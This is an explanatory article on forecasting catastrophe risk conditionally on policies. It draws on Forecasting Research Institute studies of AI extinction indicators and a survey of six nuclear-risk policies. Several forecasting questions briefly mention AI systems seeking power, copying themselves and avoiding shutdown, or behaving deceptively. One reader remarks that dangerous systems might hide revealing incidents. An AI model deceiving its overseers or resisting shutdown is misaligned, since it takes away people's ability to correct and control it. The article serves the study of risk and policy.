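# Forecasting catastrophe risk by policy instead of as a single probability of doom

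## What a single probability of doom leaves out

Catastrophe forecasting assigns probabilities to events that would kill a large share of humanity or end civilisation, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the numbers that reach the public are headline probabilities, which are single, unconditional estimates that a catastrophe will happen. In the AI debate, such an estimate is usually called p(doom). A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome if a stated event or situation comes about, such as two governments signing a treaty. Policymakers choose between possible futures, so they need to know how the risk differs from one to another.

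Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability of a catastrophic outcome. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has given 10 to 25% for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Both figures appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

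The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced the first public forecasts of AI extinction risk from superforecasters with an incentive to be accurate. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute. The median superforecaster's final forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the median AI expert's was 3%. The tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction, but the organisers added a few in a survey afterwards. They also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts against existential risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share.

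So the two groups agreed on where the next dollar should go, even though one group's headline probability was nearly eight times the other's. Two people can also report the same probability and disagree about every policy being considered.

### The headline as a weighted average

Any headline probability is an average over the policies that might come into force. Draw up a list of policies such that exactly one of them will come about. Then

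P(catastrophe) = Σ P(policy) × P(catastrophe | policy)

Here Σ means "add up over every policy on the list", P(policy) is the chance that a given policy comes about, and the vertical bar means "given". Each policy defines a branch, one of the alternative futures in a set of conditional forecasts. A forecaster's headline probability must equal this sum to be coherent, even if the forecaster never calculated it.

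Take two equally likely policies, light rules for AI companies and strict ones, and two forecasters.

| | Risk under light rules | Risk under strict rules | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 28% | 2% | ½ × 28% + ½ × 2% = 15% |
| Forecaster B | 16% | 14% | ½ × 16% + ½ × 14% = 15% |

Both report 15%. Forecaster A believes that the choice of rules decides nearly everything. Forecaster B believes that it hardly matters, and could sensibly oppose strict rules if they cost much. Anyone collecting headline numbers would put the two down as being in agreement. The gap between the branches also fixes what a campaign for strict rules is worth. If the campaign raises their chance from 50% to 60%, A's headline falls by 2.6 points and B's by 0.2. (This assumes that the rules themselves produce the gap, which need not be so.)

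Forecasters seldom publish the conditional estimates behind an overall probability of doom. In *Forecasting thread*, elifland (2022) did, giving a separate risk of existential catastrophe for each of five periods in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what people can across the board, might arrive. The risk was 65% if AGI came before 2025, 60%, 55% and 50% for the next three periods, and 45% if it came after 2060. With weights of 1%, 8%, 28%, 25% and 38%, these estimates average 50.45%, close to elifland's starting estimate of 50%. Readers could tell from the overall figure that elifland was very worried, but they needed the five estimates to see that, in elifland's view, the arrival date matters "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

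The formula also shows that a headline can fall when the risk under each policy hasn't changed. Suppose an election raises the chance of strict rules from 50% to 90%. A's headline drops from 15% to 4.6%, and B's from 15% to 14.2%, though neither forecaster has changed their estimate of the risk under either set of rules. If a government took A's 4.6% to mean that the danger had passed and dropped the strict rules, it would face the 28% risk that A expects without them. A headline can also stay the same while the risk rises under both policies. If A came to think the risks were 45% without strict rules and 5% with them, while the chance of strict rules rose to 75%, A would still report 15%.

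A single probability doesn't show whether a risk estimate fell because people reduced the danger or because scientists learned more about it. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, the philosopher Toby Ord lowered his estimate of existential risk from climate change for both reasons. Emissions were heading well below the worst of the standard pathways, partly because of human action. The UN's climate panel had also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Scientists had found that the most extreme values were less likely than they had feared, which lowers the estimated risk under every emissions policy. Ord calls this second kind of change "not causal, but evidential".

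Many headline probabilities already factor in an expected policy response. *The Precipice* (2020) estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century, allowing for serious efforts to reduce the risks. Assuming business as usual, the estimate would have been about twice as high. Someone who quotes "one in six" as the risk if nothing is done therefore understates the book's estimate by about half.

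The wording of a question can also introduce an unnoticed assumption about policy. For a public event at Harvard, the organisers took the extinction question from the 2023 researcher survey and added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", which shifts the question towards a world where nobody intervenes. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the added word as one of several likely causes of the difference. Another is that the audience was self-selected, and the data can't separate the two effects.

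People who take the risk very seriously have made similar complaints. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades. He argues that "you want action-conditional doom" and that people with the same number may hold wildly different models of the problem. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Readers objected that this question leaves unclear whether the policy would be a treaty or would come from American regulators or the heads of the leading laboratories. They also asked how low the probability of extinction would have to be, since no policy reduces it to zero. One reader wanted a bottom-line number as well, but said that the valuable numbers were mostly the chances of a bad outcome given how AI systems go wrong and the strategy used to prevent it.

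The word "doom" is a separate problem. *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out that it can refer to several events with very different probabilities, so people talk past each other. A careful definition fixes this, but it doesn't help with A and B, who could agree exactly on what counts as doom and still report the same 15%.

A single probability of doom is a quick way to notice a large disagreement. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends it for this purpose, since an employee of a leading AI company who answers "less than 1%" needs a different conversation from one who answers "80%". But discussing what anyone should do requires a separate probability for each policy.

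### Indicator, scenario and policy forecasts

Conditional forecasts differ in what stands to the right of the bar, and the difference decides who can use them.

An indicator forecast is conditional on an event to watch for, such as a warning incident. One example is the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, given that an AI-driven accident or attack has killed at least 50 people by 2031. These forecasts are useful for monitoring because forecasters commit in advance to how much such an event should change their estimate. The estimate could rise if the incident showed that AI systems are more dangerous than people thought, or fall if it frightened governments into acting in time.

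A scenario forecast is conditional on a state of the world that nobody simply chooses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes one produced by AI models. Four leading models forecast how capable the best AI system will be in six months, and then how likely an AI catastrophe is. In September 2026, each model also forecast the risk assuming that capability would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a level it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. The group's probability of catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high under that assumption. This ratio is called a relative risk, which is the risk given a policy or event divided by the risk without that assumption. A relative risk of 1.42 means the risk is 42% higher, and 0.75 means it is a quarter lower.

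A policy forecast is conditional on an action that some identifiable actor could take. The closest thing to a large current example for AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Delphi study run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The 272 participants estimated harms from 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations". For dangerous AI capabilities, the mean probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. The threshold for "catastrophic" was fairly low: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less tangible damage on the scale of a civilisation.

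A single probability of doom cannot show a drop from 21.5% to 12%. But "pragmatic mitigations" is a vague condition. It doesn't specify who would act, and two experts may have had different measures in mind, so a minister who wanted the lower risk would not know which policy to adopt. A more precise forecast would give the risk if, for example, the United States Congress made licences compulsory for the largest AI training runs by the end of 2028, and the risk if it did not.

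Whether a condition is a scenario or a decision can depend on who is considering it. Fast AI progress is a scenario for a health ministry, which can only prepare for it, but it is partly a decision for a company that sets the pace.

### What a policy's adoption reveals and what the policy causes

Even a precisely worded forecast of risk under a policy can be read in two ways. It can mean the risk in futures where the policy comes about, or the risk if someone imposed the policy on the world as it is now. Decision-makers need to know the policy's causal effect, which is the difference between the second figure and the risk without the policy.

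The probability of an outcome if a policy is adopted can differ from the policy's effect on that outcome, because governments do not adopt policies at random. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains this with an American election. Suppose forecasters say that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. That may be accurate and still be no reason to vote against the Democrats, because a bad economy in 2026 could win them the election and then persist into 2027 without their victory having caused it.

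The same thought applies to Forecaster A, who gives 28% under light rules and 2% under strict ones. Strict rules might pass mainly in futures where the public is already wary and the companies are already careful. Suppose the risk in those futures would be only 6% without the rules. Then the rules lower the risk by four points, and the other 22 points of the difference come from the caution that produced the rules. A's numbers are still correct as conditional forecasts, and they still average to 15%, because the weighted-average formula uses the risk in the futures where each policy comes about. But they aren't necessarily the numbers to compare when choosing a policy. In the example in the section on prediction markets, the conditional forecasts and the policies' effects even favor opposite choices.

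One remedy is to ask forecasters for the risk with and without strict rules, separately for a wary public and an unconcerned one, so that each comparison holds the public mood fixed. Alexander notes that ten such background factors, each with two values, would make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for AI forecasters. How well the method works is unknown. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute plan to try it on a strategy game, where, unlike in the real world, they can reload a saved position, change exactly one thing and see what follows.

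### Slow and rapid AI progress in the Wave 9 survey

The most recent large set of conditional forecasts on AI catastrophe from human experts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. For this question, a catastrophe meant AI directly killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios, and the institute also gives the unconditional median from the same wave.

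| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute describes a fivefold increase in risk by 2100, from 2% under slow progress to 10% under rapid progress. Relative to the unconditional 5%, the risk ratio is 2 for rapid progress and 0.4 for slow progress, so it helps to check which baseline a quoted ratio uses. The section on decision-makers covers whether anyone should trust probabilities this small.

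Readers cannot use the formula in reverse to work out from the table how likely the experts think rapid progress is. The two scenarios do not cover the wide range of outcomes between them, and the group's medians may not fit the formula even when every member's own numbers do. An earlier figure of 23% for the rapid scenario cannot fill the gap, because it is the average expert's forecast of the share of panellists who will say in 2030 that events best match that scenario. The institute first reported it as a plain probability and corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

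The drop from 10% to 2% also doesn't measure the benefit of a policy of slowing AI down, because the panel was forecasting risk under a scenario, not under a policy. No government or company can decree slow progress in the panel's sense, which describes what AI can do in 2030 and leaves open why. Progress might be slow because the technology has stalled, which would leave rivals little to race for. Under a treaty, rivals would still have a reason to race and be tempted to cheat, so the risk could be well above 2%. It could also be below 2% if the treaty brought inspections and safety work that a technical slowdown would not. The institute claims only that its design lets it "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

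The estimate within each scenario also depends on policy. The 10% for rapid progress is an average over everything that governments and companies might do in that scenario. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that speed raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before any catastrophe reached the threshold of 10% of humanity, so their estimates for rapid progress are already lower because of rules that nobody has written yet.

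Wave 9 included a question about a policy. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This did not count under the institute's rules because Anthropic had already released them. Panellists estimated when a restriction might come, but not how likely a catastrophe would be with and without one.

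## Conditional trees: finding the events that would change a forecast of AI extinction

The usefulness of a conditional forecast depends on the event it assumes, and there are countless possible events to choose from. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way of choosing them for one outcome, human extinction caused by AI before 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The researchers looked for indicators that people could observe within years or decades and that would change a forecaster's estimate of that risk.

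A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from today's estimate of the risk of extinction. A first event splits the future into a branch where it happens and a branch where it doesn't, and a second event splits each of those in two. Every branch ends with a new estimate of the risk.

### From an interview to a forecasting question

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for a starting estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, with "extinction" meaning a world population below 5,000. The interviewee then suggested events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee had to consider each event at least 10% likely, either on its own or given the events already in the tree. The interviewee picked the best event, estimated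 the risk of extinction if it happened, and repeated the steps for later dates such as 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

Few of these ideas were precise enough to check later whether they had come true. One expert worried about AI locking large numbers of people out of control of their own lives, for example by blacklisting them. The institute's question writers turned this into an event that happens if AI systems cross any one of five thresholds by 2030. One threshold is AI systems cutting off at least 1% of a country's population from a significant part of their money for a year. Another is AI systems keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election in a liberal democracy. The researchers call this event "administrative disempowerment". They ended up with 75 questions.

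Eight superforecasters then did a rough filter of the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each to estimate how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. They spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13 questions that remained, and 11 experts who were worried about AI answered a random few of the same questions. For comparison, the superforecasters also gave full ratings to ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting platforms.

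Keeping such forecasts consistent is hard. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if that event happens, has committed to an overall extinction risk of at least 0.5%, so an overall forecast of 0.1% would be inconsistent. The forecasters often made this mistake at first, and the survey software asked them to revise their answers.

### Value of information

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), which is how much learning the answer to a question would be expected to change a forecaster's estimate of the final outcome. Let U be extinction from AI by 2100 and c the indicator event. Then

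VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

where D measures how far a new probability q lies from an old probability p:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the forecaster's estimate would stay the same, and it grows as the new estimate moves away from the old one. The VOI formula weights D on each branch by the probability of that branch. An event that would greatly change the forecast but is very unlikely to happen therefore scores low, as does a likely event that would barely change it.

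Raw VOI is hard to compare between people. A forecaster who puts extinction at one in a million can expect to learn very little, since nearly all the evidence they foresee will confirm what they already think. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide VOI by its largest possible value, which is the value of learning for certain whether U will happen:

Maximum VOI = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), with p = P(U)

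The result is a percentage of the maximum. A score of 100% would mean that learning the indicator's outcome removed all of the forecaster's uncertainty about the question, and 0% would mean that it didn't change the forecast.

For example, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of administrative disempowerment at 0.5%, and would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if administrative disempowerment happened.

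1. The risk if the event doesn't happen follows from the other three numbers: (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5%, or about 0.05%.
2. The change on the first branch, from 0.1% to 10%, gives D = 0.367. The change on the second, from 0.1% to 0.05%, gives D = 0.00015.
3. VOI is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015, or about 0.0020.
4. The maximum for someone who starts at 0.1% is about 0.0079, so the question scores 25% of the maximum.

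That is a very high score for an event with a one in 200 chance. The score is so high because half of this forecaster's total risk of extinction lies in futures where the event happens. For the same forecaster, a 40% likely event that only doubled the risk would score about 4%.

### Which events scored highest

The table gives the superforecasters' average scores for the five best questions from the interviews and the five best from the platforms.

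| Question | Came from | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a million people and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Administrative disempowerment (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, doubles every two years (to 2030) | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power (by 2050) | Interviews | 1.59% |
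| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and fairly cheap (by 2030) | Interviews | 1.37% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| An AI passes the Turing test set for a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Brain emulation | Platforms | 0.23% |
| Human–machine intelligence parity (by 2040) | Platforms | 0.14% |
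| Compute restrictions | Platforms | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if the two kinds were equally informative). Among questions with later dates, those from the interviews were on average eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

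Popular platform questions are a weak comparison, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, because people forecast on them for their intrinsic interest and nobody chose them as clues to extinction. The interview questions were also favored, since most had passed a filter run by the same eight people who later rated them. The researchers included two questions picked at random from the bottom half of the filter, and these scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the best platform questions. So the advantage comes from interviewing and filtering together. The filter was crude, though. It rejected the question about a million deaths, which ranked first when the researchers brought it back for a later survey.

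The averages also depend heavily on single answers. On the administrative disempowerment question, the superforecaster in the worked example would raise the estimate of extinction a hundredfold. The other seven would on average not change theirs, yet the group's mean relative risk is 13. Without that one person, the question's score would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, well below the scores for revenue and pathogens. The question about a million deaths also ranked where it did because of one strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean because an outlier in a tiny sample may represent a real faction in a larger one. That's a fair reason to keep the answer, but it doesn't make the ranking reliable. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant.

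Between February and May 2024, seven of the superforecasters filled in a full tree for four of the best questions. Each forecaster estimated the probability of all 16 combinations of these yes-or-no events and the risk of extinction under each. The researchers used the weighted average from the previous section to show them the overall probability of extinction their answers implied. If all four events happened, the group's estimate would be 10.7 times its starting level, and if none did, 0.3 times. The starting level had risen from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94%. Two forecasters had raised their estimates about fourfold, perhaps because of events in the meantime or because thinking through the combinations changed their minds.

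### Where experts and superforecasters differed

The 11 experts began from an average risk of 16.8%, and other events would change their minds.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| High AI investment and weak safety indicators by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| Human–machine intelligence parity by 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
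| Extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |

The experts cared most about whether anyone would align an AI system, which roughly means making it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The superforecasters gave more weight to concrete harm. Both groups ranked administrative disempowerment first among the questions that resolve by 2030.

The answer to the question about aligned AGI is yes if, by 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and well aligned. That would be true in a world full of dangerous AGI, but also in a world with no AGI at all. A yes would raise the experts' estimates of extinction risk by half on average and lower the superforecasters' by a fifth, perhaps because the superforecasters thought a world without AGI more likely. Both groups may agree about how dangerous unaligned AGI would be and differ only over which of these worlds a yes would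 indicate.

For the experts, later questions were also far more informative than early ones. Those due between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030. If that is right, the next few years probably won't settle the argument about AI risk.

McCaslin and colleagues tentatively suggest that government agencies may learn too little about extinction risk if they mostly track investment and new capabilities. Harms made up 20% of the topics in the interview questions but only 7% in the platform questions. But the superforecasters' third-best question was about AI revenue, so the suggestion rests mainly on the experts, only four to six of whom answered each question. The institute had also recruited its interviewees through its funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 experts put the probability of extinction above 10%. Because everyone who rated the questions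 was either a worried expert or a sceptical superforecaster, the study cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of being worried.

### Watching an event and acting on it

The interviewed experts could name an event simply because it would reveal something about the world, even if it would neither cause nor prevent extinction. McCaslin and colleagues say that they did not limit the trees to causal links or ask about causes. A tree therefore shows which events to watch, but not what to do.

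One question is whether developers will shut down an AI system that has sought power. If no such shutdown happened by 2050, the experts' estimated probability of extinction would fall to 0.6 times its starting level. The absence of shutdowns is reassuring only if it comes from AI systems behaving well. A government could also prevent shutdowns by forbidding them, which would make the world more dangerous.

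A low score can mislead in the same way. Compute restrictions, which limit access to the computing power that AI needs, are the only clear policy in the table of top scores. They come last, but they may still matter. Suppose governments would impose them only in futures where the risk would otherwise be 2%, the restrictions would cut that risk to 1%, and the risk in every other future is also 1%. News of the restrictions would then leave a forecaster's estimate at 1%, so the question would score zero even though the policy halves the risk wherever governments use it.

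The institute leaves the effects of policies to a later step in its research cycle, when forecasters estimate how much particular policies would reduce a risk.

### Why a warning incident can raise or lower the risk

The five experts who rated administrative disempowerment would, on average, raise their estimates of extinction risk to 1.9 times the starting level if it happened. Will Aldred, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, found this surprising because he saw no obvious reason for the evidence of danger to outweigh the action that a frightening incident might provoke. Aldred added that the most dangerous systems might be good at avoiding incidents that would expose them, which would make a visible incident weaker evidence of danger.

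The institute replied that the sample was very small, and that experts might not expect this type of incident to provoke a useful response. It also pointed to a parallel study in which the incidents involved many deaths or extensive damage. The worried participants in that study expected a lower risk of catastrophe after the incidents, mostly because such incidents might provoke action. Many of the same people took part in both studies.

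Both answers can be right, depending on how likely governments are to respond weakly. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% and, after a serious incident, would put the risk at 30% if governments responded weakly and 10% if they responded strongly. If a weak response has an 80% chance, the risk after the incident is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%, so the incident is bad news. If a weak response has a 30% chance, the risk is 16% and the same incident is good news. If the two responses are equally likely, the risk stays at 20%.

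Much therefore depends on how fully the question specifies the world's response. The top-scoring question requires AI to kill more than a million people without any human intending it, and an expert panel to find that the world's response has reduced the chance of a repeat within three years by less than 10%. That wording rules out an effective response, and the superforecasters' average relative risk was 23. The expert who proposed administrative disempowerment had also wanted the incident to be followed by a feeble response, such as "security theater", but the question writers left that part out, so each forecaster had to guess how the world would react. Another interviewee suggested a major AI disaster that leads the United States, China and other countries to coordinate closely on alignment. All three ideas start with a warning incident, so an agency watching for one would need to specify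 which kind to know whether its occurrence should make it more or less worried.

When the institute posted the question about a million deaths on Metaculus, it asked for a separate forecast of the response. In Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), 22 forecasters gave a 69% chance that the response would be insufficient. With 34 forecasters, the figure later rose to 80%. If they are right, someone with the illustrative numbers above should expect the risk to go up after such a disaster.

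### Twenty-two people and one gap

Even if worried experts and sceptical superforecasters would change their minds over different events, a few well-chosen events might still bring their views closer together. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. Participants forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that left the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

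The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even that small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

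The groups also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Rosenberg and colleagues compared them by calculating how much each answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would be reassured if there were no such finding, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities. But the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage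 points to 21.48.

Individual participants could still expect to learn something, since at least half of each group had a crux worth 5 to 10% of the maximum VOI. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates this with a concerned participant who starts at 25% and finds an event with a 20% chance of happening. The person's estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A skeptic who starts at 1% might find another event, also with a 20% chance, that would raise the estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. The gap between the groups barely closes because mostly different events would change their forecasts. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment research, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power.

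Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a severe outcome over the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery, with the concerned group at 40% and the skeptics at 30%. Events by 2030 could provide little evidence about a disagreement over the next four centuries.

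People who disagree about the overall probability of catastrophe can still agree on policy. One skeptic thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same response because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". The collaboration didn't ask the two groups to forecast the risk under particular policies, so it is unclear how many others would have agreed.

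Readers found the wording of the questions unclear. One commenter on the institute's post thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes from AI, so focusing on it could mislead. Readers also asked what it would mean for a system to avoid being switched off. It might rent servers from several cloud companies and restart copies of itself, or it might break into secured computing centres, which would be much harder. A forecaster's answer to the METR question could depend on which they had in mind.

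### New forecasts since 2023

In August 2024 the institute put the extinction question and four of its best indicators to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of ten questions. In *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024), 76 forecasters put the chance at 2%. That is eight times the superforecasters' average in the study and about an eighth of the experts' average.

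Fewer people have forecast the indicators. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, 16 forecasters put the chance at 7.9%, compared with 16% for the superforecasters in the study and 37% for the experts. The forecasters in Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024) gave 40%, higher than either group. In Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, 12 forecasters put the chance that a power-seeking system would be shut down at 70%, compared with 38% for the superforecasters and 54% for the experts. The groups disagree about how likely the events are, but the figures don't measure how much the events would matter.

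That requires forecasters to estimate the probability of extinction with and without each event. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* collects such estimates. The probability was 34% with administrative disempowerment and 8% without it, and 66% after an AI catastrophe with an insufficient response and 4% after one with an adequate response. Only two people had traded, so the numbers are nearly useless as estimates. But the market does separate the two kinds of response, which the puzzle about warning incidents requires.

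Five of the 75 original questions carry dates of 2026 or 2027, but the superforecasters rated none of them in full. A better early test is a question on deceptive AI, due by 2030. It can come true in three ways, one of which is that a top AI laboratory publicly reports that one of its own leading systems behaved deceptively. Laboratories have since published such reports, at least about behaviour in tests, so on a literal reading the answer is already yes. The expert who proposed the idea had in mind something more serious, a system that caused harm after release and was found not to have done so by mistake.

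In 2023, the superforecasters gave this question a 32% chance of resolving yes and expected a yes to raise their estimates of extinction risk to 3.2 times the starting level on average. The experts gave it a 66% chance and expected a yes to raise their estimates by only a tenth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again as the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their estimates as much as they expected.

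## Forecasting what six policies would do to the risk of nuclear war

The Forecasting Research Institute's work on conditional trees showed which events to watch but left the effects of policies to later research. The institute and the Open Nuclear Network, an Austria-based organisation that works to reduce the risk of nuclear use, asked about both events and policies in a study of nuclear war. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters. Experts needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. The survey about events ran from March to May 2024, and the one about policies ran from June to August. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys.

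A catastrophe meant nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045, the centenary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The median expert gave this a 5% chance, though the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%. The median superforecaster gave it a 1% chance. In a shorter survey of 401 members of the American public, the median was 10%.

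### What would raise the risk

For each event, participants estimated the chance that it would happen by 2030, and the risk of catastrophe if it did and if it didn't. The table shows the median estimates for some of the events.

| Event by 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: relative risk | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 deaths in a year of fighting between Russia and the United States | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
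| The same between Russia and another NATO country | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| A state launches nuclear weapons because it wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| A nuclear weapon explodes by accident | 1% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |

The Taiwan figures are the least reliable, since only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters gave a relative risk for an invasion. Many other events left the median forecast unchanged, including a North Korean nuclear test, a summit between rival leaders and an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

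The relative risk for an accidental explosion was 1, but participants disagreed about its effect. About half of the experts would raise their forecast after one, while roughly 15% of all participants would lower it because the shock might push governments to act. Forecasters of AI risk disagreed about warning incidents for the same reason.

### The six policies

The first survey let forecasts reflect what an event revealed, so a participant could lower the forecast after an arms control treaty merely because signing it showed that relations had improved. In the second survey, Williams and colleagues told participants to count only a policy's causal effect, though nobody can check how well participants did this.

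All participants answered questions about six policies. Each policy's description named the actors and gave a completion date, which makes these conditions much more precise than the "pragmatic mitigations" in the survey on AI risks. The table gives the median forecast reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

| Policy | What would have to happen | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | All nine nuclear-armed states take part in a secure network linking their leaders | 25% | 15% |
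| Failsafe reviews | All nine look for ways in which an accident or mistake could lead to nuclear use, and plan how to prevent it | 20% | 10% |
| AI risk assessment | The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain develop a joint framework for judging the risks of AI in nuclear command and communications, and agree not to use high-risk models there for the time being | 20% | 7% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | All nine sign and ratify it | 10% | 5% |
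| End of sole authority | The United States removes the president's power to order a nuclear launch alone | 10% | 3% |
| Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty | The same five states, India and Pakistan sign a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons | 9% | 3% |
| All six together | | 50% | 42% |

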